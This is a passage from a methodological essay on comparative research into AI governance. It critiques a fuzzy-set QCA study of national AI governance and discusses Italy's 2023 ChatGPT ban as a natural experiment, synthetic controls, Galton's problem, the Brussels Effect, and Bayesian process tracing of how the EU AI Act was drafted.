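It is also unclear how both recipes for centralised governance could have survived the stricter threshold of 0.85, as Sun and Chen report. The row with France and Russia has a consistency of 0.83, and rounding can't explain the difference. Without that row, the recipe of high income and weak research disappears, leaving only the recipe of weak research and high risk.

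Calibration makes the groups less solid than the labels suggest. Germany's raw research score is 0.133, on an index where the United States gets 0.993. Sun and Chen set the crossover at 0.099 and full membership at 0.794. The standard formula first works out how far Germany is above the crossover,

3 × (0.133 − 0.099) / (0.794 − 0.099) = 0.147

and then converts this to a membership score of 1/(1 + e^−0.147) = 0.54. Singapore's raw score of 0.120 becomes 0.52 in the same way. Both countries count as having strong research capacity, while France, with a raw score of 0.078, counts as weak. All three are much closer to one another than to the United States.

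The crossover of 0.099 is exactly halfway between Singapore and France, which rank fourth and fifth for research. The crossovers for ethical risk and decentralisation are also midpoints between the fourth and fifth countries. So "strong research capacity" means "in the top half of these eight countries", whatever the theory behind it. If Sun and Chen had added Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom and set the crossover the same way, Germany and Singapore might well have been counted as having weak research capacity, even though nothing in either country had changed.

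### China as the most decentralised country

China gets 0.97 for decentralised governance, the highest score of the eight and well above Germany's 0.69. Many readers will find this odd, since China requires some AI services to be registered.

To calculate the score, Sun and Chen counted national strategies and laws, local policies and laws, open AI models and datasets, and developer communities. They combined these counts with an index of how active companies, universities and civil society are in responsible AI. Because most of these measures are counts, a huge country with many provinces and a large AI industry will probably score well.

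Sun and Chen defend the result by citing China's long practice of testing policies locally. Shanghai passed the first provincial-level AI regulation in 2022, and Shenzhen and Beijing have their own AI programmes. This is a real form of decentralisation. But a province may write dozens of AI policies because the central government told it to, and a company can publish open models and still need permission to launch a chatbot. The index measures how many bodies take part in AI policy and development better than it measures who has the final say.

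The difference matters because the main finding depends on China. If China's outcome score were 0.03 instead of 0.97, the consistency of the main recipe would fall from 0.86 to 2.14/3.38 = 0.63. No row would reach 0.80 for decentralised governance, so the analysis would produce no recipe for it. Even with a score of 0.40, which would still make China more decentralised than Brazil, the row with Germany and Singapore would drop below 0.80.

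Theories that try to explain every case are especially easy to refute. Mahoney and Terrie (2007) note in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science* that changing the value of one or a few variables is often enough to do so.

The measures also overlap, which better coding of China wouldn't fix. Sun and Chen's index of research capacity includes the number of AI systems a country has developed, while their index of decentralisation includes the number of open models and datasets. A country with a large AI industry will tend to score high on both, so some of the link between strong research and decentralised governance may come from counting similar things twice.

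### Authoritarian governments and AI development

Filgueiras used fuzzy-set QCA on 30 developing countries and found that authoritarian governments did better at producing AI development. The data came from the OECD and the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, which rates political and economic conditions in developing countries.

Taken together, the studies by Filgueiras and by Sun and Chen don't show that authoritarian states centralise AI governance and then develop AI faster. Sun and Chen rate China as the most decentralised of their eight countries and Russia as the most centralised, so there are authoritarian states at both extremes. They also explain how states organise governance, whereas Filgueiras explains what AI policy achieves, and a finding at one level of outcome doesn't carry over to another.

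Filgueiras's result is also weak evidence about rich democracies, because the study covers only developing countries. Better results under authoritarian governments could have many explanations. Such governments may spend more on AI, or they may govern more of the larger economies in the group. A recipe that contains authoritarian rule would be consistent with any of these explanations. Having 30 countries helps, since more rows of the truth table will contain cases, but it doesn't rule out chance.

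### What happens with random data

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson proposed testing QCA by shuffling the data so that any real pattern disappears, then seeing whether the method still finds recipes. Several researchers have since run such tests.

In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, Lucas and Szatrowski (2014) tested the yes/no version of qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) and found that it routinely produced false positives when they added variables known to be irrelevant. They concluded that QCA identifies "asymmetric causal illusions".

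Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, tested the fuzzy version on three published studies by adding a condition made of random numbers to each and rerunning the analysis many times. The random condition became part of at least one recipe in 75.2% of runs for a study of welfare spending in South Korea, 99% for a study of trade reform in Latin America, and 100% for a study of EU members' views on a common foreign policy.

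These percentages probably overstate the danger for a careful researcher, because Krogslund and colleagues drew their consistency thresholds at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, and many runs used thresholds that hardly anyone would defend. Their evidence on small changes is harder to dismiss. In the trade study, moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the recipe. In the welfare study, a model with only three conditions produced nine different solutions across all the possible settings. The number of possible solutions more than doubled when one crossover point moved by up to 2.5%.

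Defenders of QCA had argued that sensible thresholds would filter out random patterns. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested this on a very large number of random datasets of 10 to 60 cases. Thresholds did help, but the benefit depended on the data. When only 10% of cases had the outcome, raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the chance of a false result from about 50% to 20%. When 90% had it, the same change slightly increased the chance. This makes sense because a random group of cases will usually look consistent with an outcome that nearly every case has.

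Requiring more cases in each row was the most effective protection against false results, and each extra case cut the odds of one by about half on average. Sun and Chen accepted rows with a single country, which is hard to avoid with only eight countries. If they had required two, they would have lost the rows for Brazil and India. The only row left for centralised governance would have been the one with France and Russia, and France leans slightly towards decentralisation.

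*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller 2015) adapts a permutation test to QCA. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a result as strong as the real one. The test also adjusts for QCA studies examining many combinations at once. Braumoeller applied it to a study of protest movements in the Arab Spring and found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

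Sun and Chen's eight countries allow a rough version of this test. Four have strong research capacity (a score above 0.5), four have decentralised governance, and three have both. There are 70 ways to choose which four countries are decentralised. In 17 of them, at least three of the four also have strong research capacity, so chance alone would produce a match this good 17/70 = 24% of the time. That figure is for one condition, and Sun and Chen had three, which gave them more opportunities to find a match by chance.

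This version is a little unfair to them because it ignores differences of degree. China and the United States lead on both measures, and the rank correlation between research capacity and decentralisation is 0.74. A correlation that strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The association may well be real, but overlap between the two indices could explain part of it. The evidence for the specific recipes is much weaker.

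### The defence of QCA

Some of the criticism had problems of its own. Rohlfing, a political scientist, refers to a "notorious mistake" in Lucas and Szatrowski's first simulation. Gibson and Vann report that two other papers couldn't replicate one result critical of QCA from the 2014 journal symposium on the method.

Another reply is that critics blame QCA for difficulties that every method has. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Hug, 2013) found that ignoring measurement error while using QCA to explore data can lead to dramatically misleading conclusions. *Surprised, anyone?* (2015) answers that this is unsurprising, since measurement error threatens all empirical research. That is fair, but the size of the threat differs between methods, and a method that turns 0.79 into a no and 0.81 into a yes will amplify some small errors.

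Defenders also stress that researchers using QCA shouldn't rely on software alone. They should know their cases well, choose calibration points for good reasons, and go back to the cases when the results look strange. Krogslund and colleagues accept that an expert might choose accurate values and include only relevant conditions, so they don't recommend giving up the method. They suggest first reporting the results for a wide range of settings, and only then using knowledge of the cases to argue for one of them.

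Case knowledge is a weaker safeguard when researchers apply it after seeing the results. Sun and Chen explain Singapore, which contradicts their main recipe, by its tradition of central planning and its wish to balance innovation with the public interest. They explain France, which contradicts one of their recipes for centralisation, by its efforts to involve many groups. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers could find similar ones for almost any country that didn't fit. Sun and Chen then infer that a balanced approach is the best way to govern AI, though they analysed why states choose an approach and didn't test how well any approach works.

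In *Set-Theoretic Comparative Methods*, Collier (2014) credited QCA's developers with taking equifinality seriously and with showing that an outcome and its absence can have different explanations. He thought it was too early to judge particular simulations, but that together they raised very strong concerns. He also quoted a leading textbook's conclusion that QCA is "not vastly inferior to other comparative methods" and called this faint praise. He would rather researchers pursued the same goals with more traditional qualitative methods.

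That advice suits AI governance at present, because there are too few jurisdictions to fill even a small truth table. A table like Sun and Chen's is still useful for laying out the cases and seeing which combinations nobody has observed. It also helps researchers decide what to look for next. If strong research capacity leads governments to share power over AI, there should be signs of it in Germany, such as officials giving companies a role because they need the companies' expertise. Researchers can check for such signs by using process tracing to study how Germany made its decisions.

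## More observations, and laws that copy one another

Researchers who have too few jurisdictions usually divide them into smaller cases. A researcher with five countries can study five industries in each, which gives 25 cases, or compare each country before and after a law.

In *Comparative Research Designs in the Study of Regulation*, Levi-Faur (2003) describes four ways to do this. Researchers can compare nations, sectors, periods before and after a major event, or international regimes (sets of rules that states agree on, such as those for trade or shipping). Each choice rests on a guess about where the important differences are. Researchers who compare nations expect a country to treat its sectors alike, while those who compare sectors expect each sector to be regulated in much the same way everywhere. Levi-Faur recommends combining two of the four, so that the results can prove the guess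 wrong. The example below applies his design to invented findings on medical AI and hiring AI in two countries.

| | Sectors alike | Sectors differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries alike** | Both countries regulate both. Look for a global cause. | Both regulate only medical AI. Look at the sectors. |
| **Countries differ** | One country regulates both, the other neither. Look at national politics. | One regulates both, the other only medical AI. Both levels matter, so ask when each does. |

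Levi-Faur's main example is Steven Vogel's *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996), which covers five sectors in five countries. Vogel studied four of these 25 cases in depth, telecoms and finance in Britain and Japan, and concluded that national differences mattered most. Levi-Faur admires the design but points out that telecoms and finance were both fast-changing global industries, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal differences between sectors. A study of AI rules for chatbots and image generators would have the same weakness.

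Dividing a country into smaller units only helps if the supposed cause varies among them. A horizontal AI law applies to every sector at once, so studying 25 sectors in one country still gives only one test of the effect of passing such a law.

### American states and Chinese provinces

American states share a constitution and a federal government, so comparing them holds constant much that differs between countries. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, applied qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to 385 AI bills from all 50 states. States tended to have many bills if they had either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, or high income and a Democratic governor. They tended to have few if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, an older population with low income, or an older population with a Republican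 governor.

Fifty cases fill a truth table far better than eight. But the outcome measured is bills introduced, and a legislator can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. The definitions are also loose. Denford and colleagues describe low activity as the absence of AI legislation, although every state had at least one bill, and they give the study period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and as the 2025 session in another.

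None of their conditions covers whether one state copied another. Six states, including California and New York, fit both recipes for high activity. If legislators in five of them had adapted a bill from the sixth, the recipes would fit equally well, but they would rest on one decision to write a bill and five to borrow it. Legislators may also prefer to borrow from states run by their own party, which would make copying look like an effect of party.

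In China, the link between cases is explicit. The central government published a national AI plan in 2017, and Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh examined how the 31 provinces responded in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*. They counted a provincial plan only if it cited the national one, and 24 provinces had such a plan by May 2023. Those 24 plans provide little evidence about why governments decide to plan for AI, because the central government had already made that decision.

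Provincial AI plans are more useful for studying how provinces carry out a national policy. Guizhou took 70 days to issue its plan, while the municipality of Beijing took 2,123. For 2020, the provinces' output targets for the core AI industry added up to 432 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target. But the provinces were still watching one another, and Anhui's plan gives other provinces' AI plans as a main reason for its own.

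(The QCA result on speed is weak. Khanal and colleagues link fast adoption to strong companies, political influence and weaker universities, and name Shandong, Fujian, Guangdong and Anhui as the matching cases. By their own count of days, none of the four is among the five fastest, and Anhui is 18th of 24.)

### One law, twenty-seven enforcers

EU members are a poor set of cases for studying why governments adopt AI laws. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Counting each as a separate decision to regulate AI would count the same EU decision many times.

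Enforcement is a better subject, because national authorities can apply the same text differently. Schrepel argues that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do. A researcher could compare the authorities' staff, inspections and fines. The AI Act offers little to compare yet, because the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems and the Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

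Privacy law has a longer record. In spring 2023 the GDPR applied equally in Italy, France, Spain, Austria and Portugal, but only the Italian regulator used it to stop ChatGPT.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day and restored the service on 28 April. Because the order surprised nearly everyone and the regulator's reasons were unrelated to productivity, economists treated it as a natural experiment, an event that exposes some people and not others to a change, almost as in a designed experiment.

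Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) within three weeks. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, on data from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

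That figure is for releases, which are packaged versions of software that others can download. About 2.4% of users with an organisational affiliation made a release on a given day, and the ban lowered the Italian rate by 1.2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures in two groups of users over those two days, and only this one of the eight results was significant. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

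A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more developers, more countries and different measures. They found no significant change in overall output, but developers with newer accounts became *more* likely to produce something on a given day. They suggest this happened because ChatGPT gave wrong answers that beginners took a long time to detect and fix.

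Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, then studied 16 weeks instead of a few days and found the opposite for beginners.

| Study | Developers | Compared with | Period | Overall output | Less experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days before and after | Releases down about 50%, other measures unchanged | Mixed |
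| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and after | No significant change | Up 8–9% |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

The results could all be right if the ban freed beginners from bad advice for a few days and slowed them down over a month. But the two teams also disagree about whether Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that they could, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither was available in Europe until later.

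Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates are mixed when averaged over four-week periods. The estimates measure Italian output relative to the comparison countries, with the last week before the ban set to 1.

| Period | Relative Italian output |
|---|---|
| 5–8 weeks before the ban | 1.04 |
| 1–4 weeks before the ban | 0.99 |
| During the ban | 0.95 |
| 1–4 weeks after the ban | 1.01 |

Relative output fell by about 5 points before the ban and by another 4 when it began. The recovery is better evidence that the ban had an effect, since a steady decline would have continued after ChatGPT became available again.

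*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites the 2023 paper for a significant drop in coding productivity, 18 months after Kreitmeir and Raschky withdrew that conclusion. None of these estimates would be a good guide to the effects of a ban today, because AI models now write code far better than ChatGPT did in 2023.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared companies within Italy. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, they found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. The Italian market as a whole didn't change significantly, and they say they can't accurately estimate how it would have done without the ban. The gap between firms doesn't show the total loss across the country. If exposed firms lost 4.5% and an equally large group of other firms gained 4.5%, the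 gap would be 9 points and the total loss would be zero.

Their later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), makes a tighter comparison. During the ban, Italian financial analysts issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same company. This rules out differences between companies as an explanation, but not something else that affected analysts in Italy that month.

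### Why 88,022 developers are still one case

The Italian regulator made one decision, in one country, once. Every Italian developer in these studies experienced that decision along with everything else that happened in Italy in April 2023. A strike, a run of public holidays or the end of a large software project could move the national average, and adding more Italian developers wouldn't remove the error:

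error² = (national error)² + (spread between developers)² / (number of developers)

Suppose ordinary national events move average output by 3 points, and the changes in individual developers' output have a standard deviation of 200 points. The total error is √(9 + 2) = 3.3 points with 20,000 developers and still 3.0 points with a million.

All three studies of developers included only the second term in their standard errors. They clustered the errors by user, which allows for one developer's results to be related from week to week but treats different developers as independent. Bonabi and colleagues' standard error is about 2 points. If national events add an error of 3 points, the total is about 3.6 points, and the 6.4% fall is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

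Clustering by country doesn't solve this. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) explains that when only one unit is treated, that unit determines the estimate and leaves no information about how much treated units vary. In the paper's simulation with one treated unit, 100 untreated units and no real effect, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was 15%.

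Researchers can estimate normal variation from untreated places or earlier periods if they assume that Italy in April 2023 would have behaved like them without the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky did some of this in 2024. They pretended that the ban had started a week earlier, then before Easter 2022, and found no comparable effect either time. These checks are useful, but with only three periods, the real one would rank first by chance one time in three.

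### What a synthetic control adds

A synthetic control, like the "synthetic EU" that Tomić and Dragičević built, replaces a hand-picked comparison country with a weighted average of several countries. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015) recommend it in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* as a systematic way to choose comparisons. The researcher looks for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the average track the treated country as closely as possible before the event.

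Suppose Italian output was 100 and then 104 in the two months before the ban, while French output was 90 and 96 and Spanish output was 110 and 112. Giving France and Spain half the weight each reproduces the Italian figures exactly. During the ban, French output is 98 and Spanish output is 114, so their weighted average, the synthetic Italy, is 106. If Italy's actual output is 101, the estimated effect of the ban is −5.

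The researcher then runs a placebo test, as Tomić and Dragičević did, ranking Italy's gap against those of countries that had no ban. Countries whose synthetic versions fit badly before Italy's ban usually count for less, since a poor fit produces large gaps even without one. Unlike the developer studies, this test measures how likely such a gap is to arise by chance at the country level, where the ban applied. But the test needs at least 20 countries to reach a p-value of 0.05. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviews 31 applications and finds that small datasets are very common.

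Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control in 2023, but only for Italians' attempts to get around the ban, measured by searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity software Tor. With 25 EU countries in the data, a placebo ranking could have given a p-value as low as 0.04. Nobody seems to have done the same for developers' output, though GitHub has users in every EU country.

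Results can still depend on which countries are available for the average. Abadie and colleagues' own example was the economic cost to West Germany of German reunification. Klößner et al. found in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* that the result depended largely on one comparison country, the United States. Francis objected in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"* that the study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could exaggerate the cost, and that it labelled nominal GDP as real. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) corrected the label in *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* and reported identical results except for columns in two tables. Abadie (2021) warns against applying the method without attention to context.

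A synthetic control also assumes that the event did not affect the comparison countries. That is plausible for a month-long ban in Italy, but much less so for the AI Act, which binds American companies that sell in Europe and may have changed what other governments do. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) adapts the method to comparison units that the event may have affected, but its placebo procedure still relies on some unaffected units, which may not exist for a law with worldwide reach.

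### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently, since societies that had inherited or borrowed a custom from the same source were copies of one case. Researchers now call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

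Khanal and colleagues list four ways that policies spread between governments: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. A government might learn from a neighbour's mistakes, relax its rules to attract AI companies, copy a prestigious law without studying its effects, or act because a higher authority requires it. Not all of these make governments more alike. If Britain keeps its AI rules light to attract companies from the EU, its rules differ from the EU's because Britain is responding to the EU.

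When outcomes do tend to move together, a simple formula gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for n independent cases and larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ for equally correlated cases. For 20 jurisdictions with ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about three.

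| Number of cases | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Adding more cases helps very little when they are correlated, because the effective number of independent cases can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two cases. At ρ = 0.3, going from 20 jurisdictions to 200 raises the effective number only from about 3.0 to 3.3.

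In practice, some cases are more strongly correlated than others. In Vogel's study, sectors in the same country share a government. If the correlation is 0.6 within each country and zero between countries, each group of five sectors gives about as much information as 1.5 independent cases. All 25 cases together give about as much as 7, which is still more than the 5 from studying one sector in each country.

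The formula applies to estimating an average or a rate, such as the share of governments that will pass an AI law. When a researcher compares two groups, correlation can make the estimate more precise. If every American state faces the same threat from Washington, the effect of that threat cancels out when the researcher subtracts the Republican-leaning states' average from the Democratic-leaning states' average. With the same correlation of 0.3 between every pair of states, the variance of that difference is 30% lower than with independent states. The comparison becomes less precise when states copy mainly within their own group, because the effects of copying then don't cancel out.

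Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for national AI laws, and the record is too short to make one. It seems sensible to try several values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### The conditions for a Brussels Effect

The EU's influence on other places is the most discussed form of interdependence in AI governance. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 and developed the theory in a 2020 book. She wanted to explain why companies often follow EU rules in countries that don't require it, and argued that five conditions make this likely.

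| Condition | Meaning | How well AI fits |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Leaving the EU would cost companies more than complying | Well for large sellers, less well for small foreign firms |
| Regulatory capacity | The EU has the skill and powers to enforce its rules | Partly: the Commission can fine model providers but began with 36 evaluation staff |
| Strict rules | Meeting the EU standard also satisfies weaker ones | Well on paper, though most high-risk duties don't apply yet |
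| Inelastic targets | Companies can't escape by moving, because the rules follow the customer | Well: the AI Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU |
| Non-divisibility | One product for the whole world is cheaper than separate versions | Depends on the rule |

The last condition is probably the most important for AI. A company that stays in the EU will apply an EU rule everywhere if

cost of keeping two versions > cost of applying the rule outside the EU

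Suppose a company would lose €5 million a year in sales by applying the rule elsewhere. It will sell one version worldwide if maintaining two costs €8 million a year, but it will keep two if it can switch a feature off by country for €1 million.

Companies often find it hard to vary hardware by region. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023. Software and licences are easier to vary. In 2025 Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models withheld the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. A duty to test a model before release may have worldwide effects, as the charging port rule did, because the same model usually serves every country. But if Europe requires companies to tell job applicants that AI screened them, companies can easily do so only there.

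Governments can follow the EU for other reasons. They can use the EU text as a template, and companies that already comply may want their domestic competitors to face the same rules. EU standards can also spread through international agreements or as a condition of trade.

### The 2022 forecast and the evidence since

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast in 2022 that both effects were likely for parts of the AI Act. They thought large American technology firms selling systems that the Act classed as high-risk would be the most likely to apply its rules worldwide. The EU has postponed the rules for those systems until at least December 2027, so nobody can properly test that part of the forecast yet.

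The evidence on companies is suggestive but weak. The analysis that Euronews covered shows that many non-European firms mention the Act, but it doesn't show that they changed a product. Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The code requires signatories with the most advanced models to have a safety framework, and a company can't easily apply such a framework only in Europe. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the code existed. The list of signatories doesn't show what the companies added or kept because of the code, which would be the EU's contribution.

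Most of the evidence is against the EU having a strong effect on other governments' AI laws. CEPA found few imitators. Schwab and colleagues examined four areas of law in twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU had binding horizontal law in all four. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025. Colorado adopted a law on high-risk AI and then replaced it with a narrower one. South Korea is the best candidate for an imitator because its comprehensive statute has special duties for "high-impact" AI, but the statute also includes support for industry.

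So far, few governments seem to have copied the whole law. They may well have borrowed particular definitions or duties, which studies that classify entire statutes would miss. The forecast was about parts of the regime, so the lack of complete copies doesn't refute it.

### Copying or the same pressure?

Legislatures can pass similar laws without copying one another. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put AI on the agenda of many legislatures at once, and they heard about many of the same risks from many of the same experts. If they copied one another, we would expect to find different evidence than if they responded to the same pressure.

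| Evidence | If the government copied the EU | If it responded to the same pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Drafts change after the EU publishes a text | Drafts change after the shared event, whatever the EU has published |
| Wording | Arbitrary details match | Broad aims match, details differ |
| Who acts | Governments with close ties to the EU act more, at similar levels of AI use | Governments with more AI use or more incidents act more, whatever their ties |
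| Later amendments | An EU change leads to a similar change | The law changes when local conditions do |

Arbitrary details are especially useful for working out which law copied which. California's 2025 law on advanced AI resembles the EU's code because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. But the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶, the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. For the threshold, at least, that order is a likelier source than the EU's rules. The framework requirement could have come from the companies' existing practice, which the EU's drafters also knew about.

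A shared unusual detail can be much stronger evidence of copying than a general resemblance, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a law that copied the EU has a 90% chance of using risk categories, and an independent law has a 60% chance. Starting from even odds, finding risk categories raises the probability of copying only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Now suppose that half of copied laws would repeat an unusual EU threshold, but only 2% of independent laws would include it. From the same even odds, finding the threshold raises the probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or 96%.

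The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties in 2026 offers another test. If governments with similar laws delay theirs soon afterwards, and governments with unrelated AI rules don't, copying becomes a more likely explanation. This pattern wouldn't prove copying, because the same companies lobby in many capitals and could win delays in several of them without any government following the EU. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what the drafters read and whom they met. Anhui's plan is unusually helpful because it states that other provinces had acted first.

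## Tracing causes inside one jurisdiction

A researcher has to look inside the case to find out what the drafters of a law read and whom they met. *Process tracing* means testing a causal explanation against evidence from within a single case, such as dated drafts, minutes and interviews. It doesn't need a second jurisdiction, just as a detective can solve a murder without studying similar murders.

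This method suits the question of whether ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 caused the EU to add rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules, but the final Act has a chapter of them.

### The four tests as probabilities

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests of an explanation, which now have these names:

- A *straw in the wind* is slightly more likely to turn up if the explanation is true.
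- A *hoop test* looks for something that should almost certainly be there if the explanation is true. Failing does great damage, but passing proves little, because the evidence could easily be there anyway.
- A *smoking gun* rarely turns up unless the explanation is true. Finding one is strong support, while not finding one means little.
- A *doubly decisive* test strongly supports the explanation if the evidence is there and badly damages it if not.

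Early accounts described the tests in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Humphreys and Jacobs, in *Mixing Methods*, restate them as probabilities. In the strictest hoop test, the evidence has a probability of 1 if the explanation is true, so its absence refutes the explanation. In the strictest smoking-gun test, the evidence has a probability of 0 if the explanation is false, so its presence proves the explanation. Political evidence is rarely that clean, and most of it falls somewhere in between. Bayes' rule then gives

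odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the explanation is true) / P(evidence if the rival is true)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

Suppose a researcher starts from even odds that ChatGPT prompted the EU's rules, and runs a hoop test by looking for evidence that negotiators discussed ChatGPT while drafting them. The researcher has a 95% chance of finding such evidence if ChatGPT prompted the rules, and a 50% chance if it didn't, because ChatGPT was in the news anyway. Finding the evidence raises the probability that ChatGPT prompted the rules to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or 66%. Finding none lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or 9%.

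A smoking gun might be an internal memo in which officials propose the rules and cite ChatGPT as the reason. Officials don't always write such memos, so the chance of finding one is perhaps 30% if ChatGPT prompted the rules and 3% if it didn't. Finding the memo raises the probability that ChatGPT prompted the rules from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.03), or 91%. Not finding it lowers that probability only to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.97), or 42%.

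| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 3% | 97% | 5% |

All of these figures start from even odds. Humphreys and Jacobs point out that the same test can change a researcher's confidence a lot or very little, depending on what the researcher believed beforehand. Someone who was 99% sure of an explanation should still be 91% sure after it fails this hoop test. Someone who gave the explanation a 2% chance should raise that only to 17% after finding the smoking gun.

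In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) would drop the four labels because evidence differs by degree. They measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive. The memo provides only 10 decibels, so by their standard it would be useful but far from decisive.

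They also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals, since "the explanation is false" could mean almost anything. Their example is a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the president publicly challenged the right-wing opposition over inequality during an election campaign, and the opposition gave in to avoid losing votes. Government insiders reported that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judge this to be worth 30 decibels against the rival claim that Chile's party system encourages consensus, enough to nearly rule it out, because the party system hadn't changed. Against the claim that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose, it is worth only 3 decibels, which makes little difference.

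### What the EU's drafts contain

The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament then each adopt a position and negotiate the final text. Many of the Council's drafts of the AI Act are now public, so researchers can date each change.

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and others warned that the proposed AI Act did not address general-purpose AI, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) by Uuk, who works at the institute. But the Council of the European Union at first exempted general-purpose systems from all of the Act's requirements, in a compromise text that November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021).

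France took over the Council's presidency in 2022 and reversed this. Its May 2022 text deleted the exemption and placed duties on general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk ones, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The text's definition of general-purpose systems, in the version from the Council of the European Union (2022), covered question answering six months before ChatGPT came out. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made recommendations on general-purpose AI, also in May 2022.

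On 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, the member states' representatives unanimously agreed on a text that added a title on general-purpose AI. Certain high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but a later implementing act would specify how (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Industry already opposed the idea. In a statement dated 30 November, the day of ChatGPT's release, the business lobby group BusinessEurope (2022) objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI went against the logic of the Act.

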